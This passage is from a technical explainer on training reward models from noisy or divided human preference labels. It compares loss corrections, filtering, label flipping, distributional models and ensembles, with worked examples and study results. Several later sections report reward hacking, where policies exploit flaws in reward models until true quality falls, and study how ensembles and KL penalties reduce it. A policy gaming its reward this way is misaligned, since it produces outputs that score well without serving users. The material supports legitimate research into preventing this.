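Smoothing shrinks the gaps further instead of undoing the effect of swaps, because on average it acts like swapping another share α of the labels. In the example above, swaps reduced a rate of 0.90 to 0.70, and smoothing with α = 0.25 then reduces it to 0.60, for a gap of 0.41. Smoothing makes the gaps less accurate but protects against memorisation, which can help even when the labels are right. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on only the tenth of the pairs with the strongest preferences, the training loss soon approached zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose. Smoothed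 labels improved the model's performance considerably.

### Subtracting the expected error

Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss that removes the effect of swaps on average. Theirs is

[(1 − ε) L(preferred, rejected) − ε L(rejected, preferred)] / (1 − 2ε).

It looks like smoothing with a minus sign in place of the plus. To see why it works, let a be the ordinary loss under the correct label and b the loss under the reversed one. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct, and the formula gives [(1 − ε)a − εb]/(1 − 2ε). With probability ε the label has been swapped, so a and b change places. Weighting each case by its probability and adding them up, the terms in b cancel, and what remains is

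a[(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε) = a,

because (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. The average over random swaps is exactly the loss on correct labels.

For example, when ε = 0.25, the corrected loss is 1.5 times the loss under the given label minus 0.5 times the loss under the opposite label. If the reward model scores the better response 2.2 higher than the other, the ordinary loss is a ≈ 0.105 under the correct label and b ≈ 2.303 under the swapped one. The corrected loss is then −0.99 for a correct label and 3.40 for a swapped one. With three quarters of labels correct, the corrected loss averages about 0.105, which equals a.

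The corrected loss is right on average but behaves oddly on a single pair. For a gap g, L(rejected, preferred) is g larger than L(preferred, rejected), so the smoothed loss is the ordinary loss plus αg, and the corrected loss is the ordinary loss minus εg/(1 − 2ε). Smoothing therefore penalises wide gaps, whereas the correction rewards them, however wide they become. Chowdhury and colleagues note that their method moves the weights more aggressively than the alternatives, including in the wrong direction when a label has been swapped. They argue that the net movement is still faster in the right direction because correct labels outnumber swapped ones. This holds as long as the pairs affect shared features. If a network can memorise pairs one by one, the updates from correct labels don't cancel those from swapped ones, and the correction strengthens the incentive to memorise.

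It also requires a value for ε. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the developer knows it, and suggest choosing it in practice by testing several values on held-out data. Their formula shows what a wrong guess does. If the true swap rate is ε and the developer enters e, the fitted rate becomes

½ + (p − ½)(1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2e).

For a pair with p = 0.9 and a true swap rate of 0.25, the results are as follows.

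| Assumed swap rate e | Fitted rate | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| 0.25 (correct) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | Grows without limit |
| Above 0.30 | None exists | Grows without limit |

If a developer's estimate of the label error rate is too low, some of the shrinkage in the reward gap remains, which does little harm. If the estimate is too high, even by five points, training treats the better response as one that should always win and widens the gap for as long as it runs. A cautious developer should therefore choose a low estimate. Agreement rates don't help much in choosing it, because errors and near-ties can produce the same rate. If a 70–30 split comes from sincere disagreement, adjusting it to 90–10 adds an error.

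The experimental results conflict on whether smoothing improves on the ordinary loss. In the movie-review test with 40% of labels swapped, a policy trained against a reward model with the corrected loss reached an average true reward of 0.94, compared with 0.87 for smoothing and 0.78 for the ordinary loss. Chowdhury and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model and uses the change in the policy's log-probability as the score. With DPO, the corrected loss reached 0.99, matching training on correct labels, while the ordinary loss reached 0.88 and smoothing 0.83.

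Nishimori and colleagues could not reproduce this advantage on more realistic tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 20,000 pairs each from Anthropic's dialogues and UltraFeedback, and another language model judged the answers against reference responses. With 40% of labels swapped, the corrected loss won 79.7% of comparisons on the dialogues and 55.2% on UltraFeedback. Ordinary DPO did about as well, winning 79.6% and 55.5%, even though the corrected loss was given the true swap rate. One likely reason is that the correction mainly restores the size of the gaps, which may matter little after a single pass over the data. The movie-review pairs were also unusually clear-cut, which fits the assumption that every contradiction is a random mistake.

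### Losses that need no swap rate

Nishimori and colleagues propose a different kind of loss, whose values for a gap z and the opposite gap −z always add up to the same constant K. They call such losses symmetric. If ℓ is symmetric, its average under random swaps is

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

This is the loss on correct labels multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The same scores minimise both losses, so the developer does not need to know ε.

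One example is the sigmoid loss, ℓ(z) = 1/(1 + e^z), which never exceeds 1 however badly the model disagrees with a label. Its pull is also weak when the model strongly agrees or strongly disagrees with a label. A pair pulls with a strength of 0.09 whether the model agrees or disagrees with its label by 2.2. If a quarter of the labels are swapped, the correct ones therefore supply three quarters of the pull, compared with one quarter under the ordinary loss. In the digit experiment with 30% of labels swapped, the sigmoid loss reached 80.9% accuracy and the ordinary loss 66.2%. Symmetry alone does not explain this, because a straight-line loss, which is symmetric but whose pull never weakens, reached only 70.0%. The straight-line loss also did much worse than the others when no labels were swapped.

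On the language tasks, with 40% of labels swapped, the sigmoid loss beat ordinary DPO by 2.5 points on the dialogues and 5.2 on UltraFeedback. It was already 1.3 and 3.0 points ahead with no labels swapped, so only about half of its lead is due to the added swaps. The rest could partly reflect mistakes already in the data.

Symmetric losses recover only the order of responses, not the size of the gaps between their rewards. With enough data, a 55–45 preference produces as wide a gap as a 95–5 preference, so the reward model can no longer treat two responses as nearly equal when it should. Nishimori and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the right order is enough for the policy to improve on its starting point, but the improved policy can still fall well short of the best one available.

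### Removing suspect labels

All these losses treat every pair alike. Filtering is meant to find and remove pairs with wrong labels, so in principle it can also deal with errors that cluster on certain kinds of content. A high loss is the usual sign of a wrong label, because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions.

Pan and colleagues add a second sign of a wrong label, disagreement with similar responses. Their method uses a frozen language model to turn each response into a list of numbers, so that similar responses lie close together. It then matches the dataset's labels to the reward model's predictions. A match is better if the two responses are similar and the label agrees with the prediction. The method makes only the best matches, up to a fixed share of the data, and ignores the unmatched labels when it updates the weights. It repeats the matching during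 training, so a label left out early can return later. The developers set the share to the proportion of labels that Cleanlab does not flag.

In their main test, they flipped 20% of the good-or-bad labels derived from ratings. On HelpSteer, the mean squared error was 0.083 with ordinary training, 0.080 with a standard loss correction and 0.063 with their filter. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it was 0.089, 0.083 and 0.057. A simpler version of the filter that ignored similarity reached 0.065 and 0.062, so leaving labels out accounts for most of the benefit. They then briefly trained policies on the resulting rewards and tested them with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. On one benchmark, the share of safe answers rose from 72.7% to 74.5% for a Qwen model and from 95.3% to 96.5% for a Llama model. These changes were much smaller than the change in the reward model's error.

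These results may not carry over to ordinary reward models. Pan and colleagues trained a small network on frozen features for up to 600 passes, which gives it far more opportunity to memorise labels than a single pass does. They also describe the flips by one rate for good labels and one for bad, although they designed the method for errors that depend on the content. The method could even backfire when the labels consistently favour a shortcut. If most labels favour long answers, a label that correctly favours a short one is the exception, and the filter will leave it out. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when errors resemble a systematic pattern.

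### Using several reward models to find and flip labels

Filtering throws away pairs that could still be useful, since a swapped label can be corrected by swapping it back. To find pairs whose labels might be swapped, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dialogues, each with the data in a different random order. For every pair, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten gaps between the chosen and rejected responses' reward scores.

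A pair about how to study for a test had a mean of −5.86 and a standard deviation of 0.75, so all ten models must have preferred the rejected response. A pair of near-identical questions about a running routine had a mean of 0.003. A pair in which the chosen response refuses to give out a singer's home address had a mean of 9.16. The standard deviation was larger at both ends of the range than in the middle, so a large spread does not by itself indicate a wrong label, and the sign and size of the mean are more useful for identifying one.

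To check the method, the team sorted held-out pairs by their mean gap and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on only 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest means, 54.4% of pairs with means near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest means. GPT-4 has its own biases and may share some with the reward models, but a range this wide is hard to explain unless the means track label quality.

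Wang and colleagues then trained new reward models on separate tenths of the training data. The two tenths with the lowest means produced models that did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and models from the next two did about as well as guessing. After the researchers flipped the labels in the lowest two tenths, those pairs produced useful models. Flipping would not help with the ambiguous pairs, for which the researchers recommend label smoothing instead.

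The procedure depends on the ten models not having memorised the labels they check. A model that has memorised a swapped label gives that pair a positive gap, which hides the mistake. Memorisation was evidently limited here, because about a quarter of the training pairs had negative mean gaps even though every model had trained on them. It would be safer to judge each pair only with models that had not trained on it.

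Agreement among the models is also weaker evidence than ten independent judgements would be, because all ten learned from the same labels. If those labels favour long answers, all ten models may too. A pair in which the labeller rightly chose a short answer could then have a strongly negative mean, and flipping its label would add a mistake to the dataset.

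## When labellers want different things

Smoothing, filtering and flipping labels all assume that some labels are wrong. Suppose instead that every labeller reads carefully and reports their true preference. They compare three responses to the same prompt, two at a time. 60% rank A above B above C, and 40% rank B above C above A. Each pair comes up equally often, and a reward model learns from the pooled choices.

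### One score for two rankings

Suppose 60% of labellers prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and all of them prefer B to C. The table shows these shares, their totals, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, with C's score fixed at zero.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
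| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | 0 |

Most people prefer A to either alternative, yet B gets the highest score. The model predicts that 58% of labellers will choose B over A, but 60% choose A. Best-of-N selection among the three would always return B. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of B over A by about 21, even though the score gap is only 0.3.

The totals in the table are a version of the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count if labellers compare all pairs equally often, the data are unlimited, and each response's score can take any value. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from the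 reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity.

At the lowest loss, the model's predicted wins for each response must add up to its actual wins. For A, the model predicts 0.42 against B and 0.78 against C. Both predictions are wrong, but they add up to A's actual total of 1.2. If we also count a tie between each response and itself, the predicted total is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score.

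Changing which responses labellers compare can therefore change the winner. Without C, A would lead B by 0.41, so C's presence determines whether A or B wins, even though everyone considers C worse than B. Adding copies of a response can also change the winner. With three extra copies of A, and labellers split evenly between copies, each A totals 2.7 and B totals 2.6. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that language models often produce such near-copies by wording the same answer in several ways. Their survey describes a corrected loss that gives less weight to responses that have many others close to them, though someone still has to decide when two responses count as close.

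Labellers can also exploit the rule. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, so A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about this incentive to misreport, although a labeller would need to know roughly how others vote to do so effectively.

Real reward models only roughly meet the theorem's assumptions. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' simulation, the learned scores followed the Borda count closely, but the responses were numbers between 0 and 1. A language model's scores all depend on the same weights, so training cannot adjust each one freely. The survey by Halpern and colleagues cites a proof that a linear reward model on fixed features can rank two responses in the opposite order to every labeller.

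### Whether B is the wrong answer

B is a defensible choice because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of people rank A last, and a developer who must give everyone the same response may well want a compromise. Critics of the Borda count usually complain that it favours bland responses over ones that some people love and others dislike.

Whether B is better on average depends on how strongly people feel, which their choices do not show. In a nearly identical example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, A is worth 10 points to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, B is worth 3 points to 90% and 1 to the others, and C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average value, at 6 points against 2.8 for B, and a majority prefers it to each alternative, but the Borda count ranks B first. B could have a higher average value than A with the same votes, for instance if the 60% barely preferred A to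 B and the 40% hated A. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

### Why combining reward models does not help

With enough data, every training run on these pooled labels approaches the same scores, with B about 0.3 ahead of A. Averaging the scores of several runs preserves that lead, and averaging their weights should too, as long as linear mode connectivity holds between the runs. With limited data, some runs may put A first by chance, and averaging makes the result match the pooled ranking more reliably.

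Even if weight averaging reduces memorisation, as Ramé and colleagues argue, that does not help here, because B's lead comes from the general pattern in the labels. Every run learns that pattern without needing to memorise anything.

The spread of an ensemble's scores is also a poor measure of disagreement between people. The spread comes from limited data and randomness in training, so it shrinks as the dataset grows, even if 40% of people still prefer B to A.

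A developer generally cannot work out the original groups from pooled pairs. If half of all people rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B, even though everyone's middle choice is now A instead of B. To identify the groups, the developer has to keep more information before training or collect it separately.

### Majority labels and vote shares

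Some developers collect several labels per pair and train only on the majority's choice. With enough labellers, the majority always picks A over B and A over C, so the reward model puts A first and the 40% who rank A last have no influence. The survey by Halpern and colleagues identifies this as the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by how many head-to-head majority votes they win.

Small panels can give a different result. A overtakes B in the fitted scores only when the majority picks A more than two thirds of the time. A majority of three randomly chosen labellers picks A 65% of the time, and a majority of five picks it 68% of the time. Choosing how many labels to buy per pair can therefore change which response the policy learns to give.

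The alternative is to train on the share of votes. For A against B the loss becomes

0.6 L(A, B) + 0.4 L(B, A),

where L(A, B) is the ordinary loss with A preferred. This is the average loss over the individual votes, so the 40% still count, but B stays first. A Bradley–Terry model can also express a split only by narrowing the gap between two scores, as Fang and colleagues point out. A pair that divides people sharply then looks the same as two nearly identical responses.

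In practice, the gap is not a usable sign of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small gaps could identify pairs on which labellers had strong and opposite preferences. They measured the chance that a divided pair has a smaller gap than an agreed one, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. Bradley–Terry models trained on every individual vote scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, and training on majority labels made little difference.

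### Scores with a spread

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. In the simplest version, the network has two outputs, a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is flexible enough to fit the example. Give A a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 10, B a mean of 0.1 and C a mean of 0, with standard deviations of 0.02 for both. The predicted shares are then 60% for A over B, 60% for A over C and almost 100% for B over C. A has the highest mean, and its large spread marks it as divisive.

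The developer still has to decide what to do with the spread. Ranking by the mean selects A, but ranking by a low percentile selects B because it penalises divisive responses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the cautious option on Anthropic's dialogues, where some labels are based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt would not reveal which one applied. They then scored 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs. A distributional model that predicts probabilities for ten score levels did so in 32.1% of pairs when ranked by its mean, but only 13.4% when ranked by its first percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary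 model. Caution suits this task because a response that is helpful by one criterion and harmful by the other should be avoided, but the same rule would penalise anything distinctive in a poem or a joke.

Distributional models detect disagreement between people better than single scores do, though not well. On the test where guessing gives 0.5, Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-spread model reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted choices about as accurately as Bradley–Terry models. A model that predicts the distribution of ratings from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Siththaranjan and colleagues' original training method did worse, and on MultiPref it predicted only 53% of choices correctly. Zhang and colleagues' version also learns from ties and from how strongly labellers preferred a response.

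A mean and spread cannot show that labellers are split into two groups. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses a distribution over discrete ratings, which can have two peaks and so represent such a split. But its main benchmark results measure how often the model picks the better response, so they are little evidence that the peaks match real groups of people.

### Anchoring the scale

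Fang and colleagues address a different weakness. Multiply every mean and standard deviation in the example by ten, and all the predicted shares stay the same. Preference pairs alone therefore don't fix the size of the spread. Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels per response, for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the probabilities of passing each threshold, then

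s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response passes the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time. Then z₁ ≈ 1 and z₂ = 0, so the response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 2.

They trained models on four datasets with split votes and tested them on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. These are the accuracies of their 3-billion-parameter models trained on two of the datasets.

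| Training data and model | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Bradley–Terry on vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% |
| MultiPref, Bradley–Terry on majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% |
| MultiPref, mean and spread without anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% |
| MultiPref, mean and spread with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3, Bradley–Terry on vote shares | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer3, Bradley–Terry on majority labels | 77.7% | 60.3% |
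| HelpSteer3, mean and spread without anchors | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| HelpSteer3, mean and spread with anchors | 83.8% | 61.4% |

The anchors clearly help on RewardBench and make little difference on PPE-P. In these rows, the anchor labels are ratings of the responses by a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Other versions use a stronger language model or an existing reward model. The anchored models are therefore trained on outside ratings that the other models don't get, and some of the gain may come from learning to copy those ratings rather than from accounting better for disagreement.

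Fang and colleagues also used their reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning, treating scores from another reward model, UltraRM-13b, as the true scores. True scores soon fell through reward hacking for the policies trained against majority labels and against the model without anchors, but kept rising or held steady for those trained against the anchored models. In best-of-N selection, ranking by lower percentiles gave better true scores. These results are encouraging evidence about reward hacking, but because UltraRM gives each response a single score, they cannot show whether the policy served people with minority tastes any better.

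### A reward model for each group

A developer who knows who gave each label can train one reward model per group of like-minded labellers. Ramé and colleagues suggest, but did not test, extending WARM this way by training reward models on different clusters of labellers, then averaging their weights in unequal proportions to produce a set of personalised policies. Their evidence that averaging works comes from models trained on the same preference pairs, and models trained on opposing preferences may be harder to merge.

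Even if the merging works, the weight given to each group's model matters. Suppose each model gives 2 points to its group's favourite response, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Averaging the scores in proportion to group size gives A 1.2, B 1.4 and C 0.4, which matches the pooled result. A comes first only if the larger group's model gets more than two thirds of the weight. Separate models let the developer choose the weights openly, or give each group its own policy. The developer also has to decide how to scale the scores, because a group whose model has wider gaps between scores will count for more in the average.

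In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) argue that labellers are hard to sort into groups because demographic traits explain only part of the variation, preferences change with context, and small groups supply too little data. They propose building a set of reward models that split in the same proportions as the labellers on each pair, without recording who the labellers are. In the example, giving weight 0.6 to a model that ranks A, B, C and weight 0.4 to one that ranks B, C, A would match every vote share exactly.

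The training procedure adds one reward model at a time, each trained to reduce the error that remains. The resulting sets matched vote shares better than the best single reward model possible in theory. Each reward model is then used to train a separate policy. Users can see several answers, pick the policy they like, or be assigned a policy at random in proportion to its weight. Averaging the reward models' scores, as in an ordinary prediction ensemble, would merge the separate views again.

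### Noise or information

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise argue that labellers share a standard and apply it imperfectly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the differences between labellers act as independent random errors with the same distribution for every response, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average value. Researchers who want to keep the disagreement reply that the differences follow patterns, such as the recurring splits over length that Zhang and colleagues found.

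The noise view is stronger for factual correctness. If 30% of labellers overlook a wrong date, their votes are no reason to give it partial credit. Majority labels are reasonable here, but checking the facts is better, since most labellers may miss the same mistake.

When labellers disagree about tone, length or format, there is a case for keeping the disagreement, because both sides can be right about what they want. Knowing about the disagreement is most useful if the product can act on it, such as by offering a choice of style. A policy that has to write one answer for everyone will still disappoint some users. Some labellers also vote for long answers as a shortcut, and a vote share includes those votes along with the ones that reflect real tastes.

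The strongest reason to record who disagrees and why is that some disagreements are about values. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, which greatly harms the students who need them. Giving stronger preferences more weight in the average would fix this case, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous elsewhere. Someone has to decide whose preferences should count, and that can't be done with better statistics.

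Halpern and colleagues, in their work on calibrated sets of reward models, accept that people may share a standard for safety. Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements in MultiPref and found that 5% were about whether to refuse at all and 20% were between two kinds of refusal. Labellers may therefore agree more often on whether to refuse than on how to word a refusal. A developer can also choose a fixed rule, such as refusing whenever some users would consider an answer unsafe.

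Common evaluations penalise such a rule. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner on 73.8% of the divided pairs in MultiPref, about as often as on pairs where people agreed. They also read the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's AI judge always preferred the response that complied.

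## Averaging the scores of several reward models

Combining reward models can remove some of the errors that arise in training, but it cannot settle whose preferences should count. A prediction ensemble turns several models' scores for a response into a single number, usually by averaging. The spread of the scores is the most common measure of a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026).

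### Ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. One takes the mean of the scores and another takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

combined score = mean − λ × variance,

where the variance is that of the models' scores for this response and the developer chooses λ. The table applies the rules to two responses, with λ = 0.5.

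| Response | Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The mean ranks B first because one model greatly overrates it, and a policy could learn to exploit that model. Using the minimum prevents this as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. But the minimum also gives an excellent response a low score if even one model underrates it.

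Taking the minimum, like applying the penalty, lowers the score more when the models disagree more, but the developer can't adjust how strongly. If five models have independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest of their scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true quality, a gap that widens as the errors spread out.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

Training on preference pairs constrains only the differences between a model's scores for the same prompt, so all of those scores can be shifted by any constant. The shifts don't affect which response has the highest mean, because they change every response's mean equally, but they can change which has the highest minimum. Suppose one model scores response A at 2 and response B at 1, while another scores A at 0 and B at 0.5. B has the higher minimum, 0.5 to 0. Adding 5 to both of the second model's scores changes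 none of its preferences, but A now has the higher minimum, 2 to 1. Differences between the models' constants also count as disagreement, which distorts the penalty for disagreement.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix the constants by adding a small term to the training loss, proportional to

(r(preferred) + r(rejected))².

This term pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero, but it may reduce accuracy. In *BaseReward*, a study of reward models for images and text, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried the same term on a single model, and accuracy generally fell as they gave it more weight. A developer who samples several responses per prompt could instead subtract each model's average score for that prompt from its score for each response.

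The size of the gaps between a model's scores also matters, even when the ensemble uses the mean, because a model whose gaps are twice as wide has twice the influence. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, subtract a constant from each model's scores and divide by a scale factor, estimating both on separate data. They note that this adjustment doesn't remove constants that vary by prompt.

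### How much error averaging removes

Write e₁, …, e_J for the errors of J models on a response, where an error is the model's score minus the response's true quality. Suppose that each error has variance σ² across responses and that the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The error of the mean score is the average of the J errors. Its variance contains J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ², all divided by J²:

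Var(error of the mean) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Dividing σ² by this result gives the effective number of models,

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

which is how many models with independent errors would do equally well. Four models with ρ = 0.6 have an error variance of 0.70σ², so they are worth 4/2.8 ≈ 1.4 independent models.

| Average correlation ρ | 4 models | 10 models | Unlimited models |
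|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The ceiling in the last column is 1/ρ. It exists because each error has two parts. Let e_j = c + u_j, where c is a shared error that every model makes on the response and u_j is a run-specific error, independent of c and of the other runs. Then ρ is the share of σ² that comes from c, and

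Var(error of the mean) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

In the example with four models, the shared part stays at 0.6σ², while averaging cuts the run-specific part from 0.4σ² to 0.1σ².

Averaging can have only a small effect on a policy. If a single model's error varies as much as true quality does, and both are normally distributed, half of any gain in score reflects a gain in true quality. Averaging four models whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.6 raises that share to 59%, and averaging unlimited models raises it only to 62.5%. With four models whose errors are independent, the share would be 80%.

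Models' errors can be highly correlated even when the models come from different developers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models from three families were worth about 1.5 independent ones. Errors are probably even more correlated among reward models that differ only in their training run.

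Both figures may be too low, because neither study could observe true quality. Afrin and Shihab judged their four models against another reward model. When that model scores a response too high, all four appear to score it too low, so its mistake looks like an error they share. Judging models against majority answers can have the same effect when people are split.

### What happens to wrong labels

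The members of an ensemble usually learn from the same preference pairs, including the same swapped labels. Suppose each of five reward models has memorised 30% of the swapped pairs, so that it scores the worse response 2 points higher on those pairs and the better response 2 points higher on the other swapped pairs. The average then ranks a swapped pair wrongly only if at least three of the five models have memorised it. If each model memorises pairs independently, this happens for about 16% of the swapped pairs, so averaging nearly halves the wrong rankings. But some pairs may be easier to memorise than others, so the models may memorise the same ones. If all five memorise the same 30%, the average is wrong on 30% of the swapped pairs, just as each model is.

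Details that a reward model memorises in training, such as an unusual phrase, can affect its scores for new responses. Averaging reduces the resulting errors if different runs rely on different details, but not if every run relies on the same phrase.

The dataset is another source of shared error. With limited data, random label swaps may by chance fall more heavily on short answers than on long ones, and every model trained on those labels will learn from the same uneven errors. Averaging over runs reduces the variation caused by randomness in training, but it doesn't reduce the error caused by randomness in the labels.

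### What disagreement can reveal

It is tempting to treat agreement among the models as a sign that a score is reliable. But when the scores are on a common scale, the shared error c is the same in all of them and cancels when one score is compared with another. Afrin and Shihab derive the expected variance of the scores around their mean as

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

With four models and ρ = 0, this disagreement is 0.75σ² and the error variance of the mean is 0.25σ². With ρ = 0.9, disagreement drops to 0.075σ² while the error variance rises to 0.925σ². The ensemble that agrees more is much less accurate because its models share most of their error, and averaging doesn't remove shared error.

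Analyzing the scores more carefully cannot reveal an error that all the models share. If five models all give a long answer a score of 3, the answer may be worth 3, or it may be worth 1 and every model may overrate it by 2. Afrin and Shihab prove the general version by showing that adding an amount to each response's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged, even when the amount differs between responses. Finding a shared error therefore requires either outside evidence, such as a human check or a mathematics problem with a known answer, or an assumption about how the errors behave.

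Outside evidence also has errors, but Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can correct for them if the measures' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625, estimates based on one measure rose as high as 1.626 as the measure was made noisier, while estimates based on two stayed within 0.004 of the true value. Real measures may not be good enough for this correction. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, the correlation between the models' rankings was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

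### An early test with swapped labels

Coste and colleagues tested whether ensembles protect a policy when many labels are wrong. Following Gao and colleagues, they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers then made a second version of the dataset with 25% of the labels swapped.

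The error rate was set at 25% because human labellers often disagree on about a quarter of pairs, but this makes the test harsher than intended. Two labellers who each independently mislabelled 25% of pairs would disagree on 37.5% of them.

Each ensemble had five reward models of the same size, either 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. All five started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same pairs, including the swapped ones, so they differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. They trained for five passes over the data instead of the usual one, which gave them more opportunity to memorise labels. The researchers then optimised the policy using best-of-N selection, with N up to 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4. They also optimised it with 3,000 steps of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement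 learning algorithm that can move the policy much further.

In best-of-N selection with the 44-million-parameter models, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model when the labels were correct, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of them were swapped. As N grew, the gold score never fell with correct labels under any of the three rules, but with swapped labels it eventually fell when the ensemble used the mean, though not when it used the minimum or the disagreement penalty.

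With PPO, the minimum and the penalty reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering the final gold score. A single reward model trained on the swapped labels needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which left the policy with a much lower final gold score.

Percentage gains in a score depend on where its zero lies, so win rates are easier to interpret. The table shows how often the gold model scored the ensemble's response higher than a single reward model's when 25% of the labels were swapped. The disagreement penalty used λ = 0.5.

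| Size of each reward model | Optimisation | Mean | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-N | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-N | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The choice of rule made little difference in best-of-N selection. With 44-million-parameter models, all three rules had win rates between 57.8% and 58.3%. It mattered more with PPO, where the penalty added 7 or 8 points and the mean score of the smallest models worked no better than a single model's score. Coste and colleagues also ran 44-million-parameter models with 35% of the labels swapped and found that the ensembles still improved the final score and reduced reward hacking. Adding a fifth model to an ensemble of four usually changed little.

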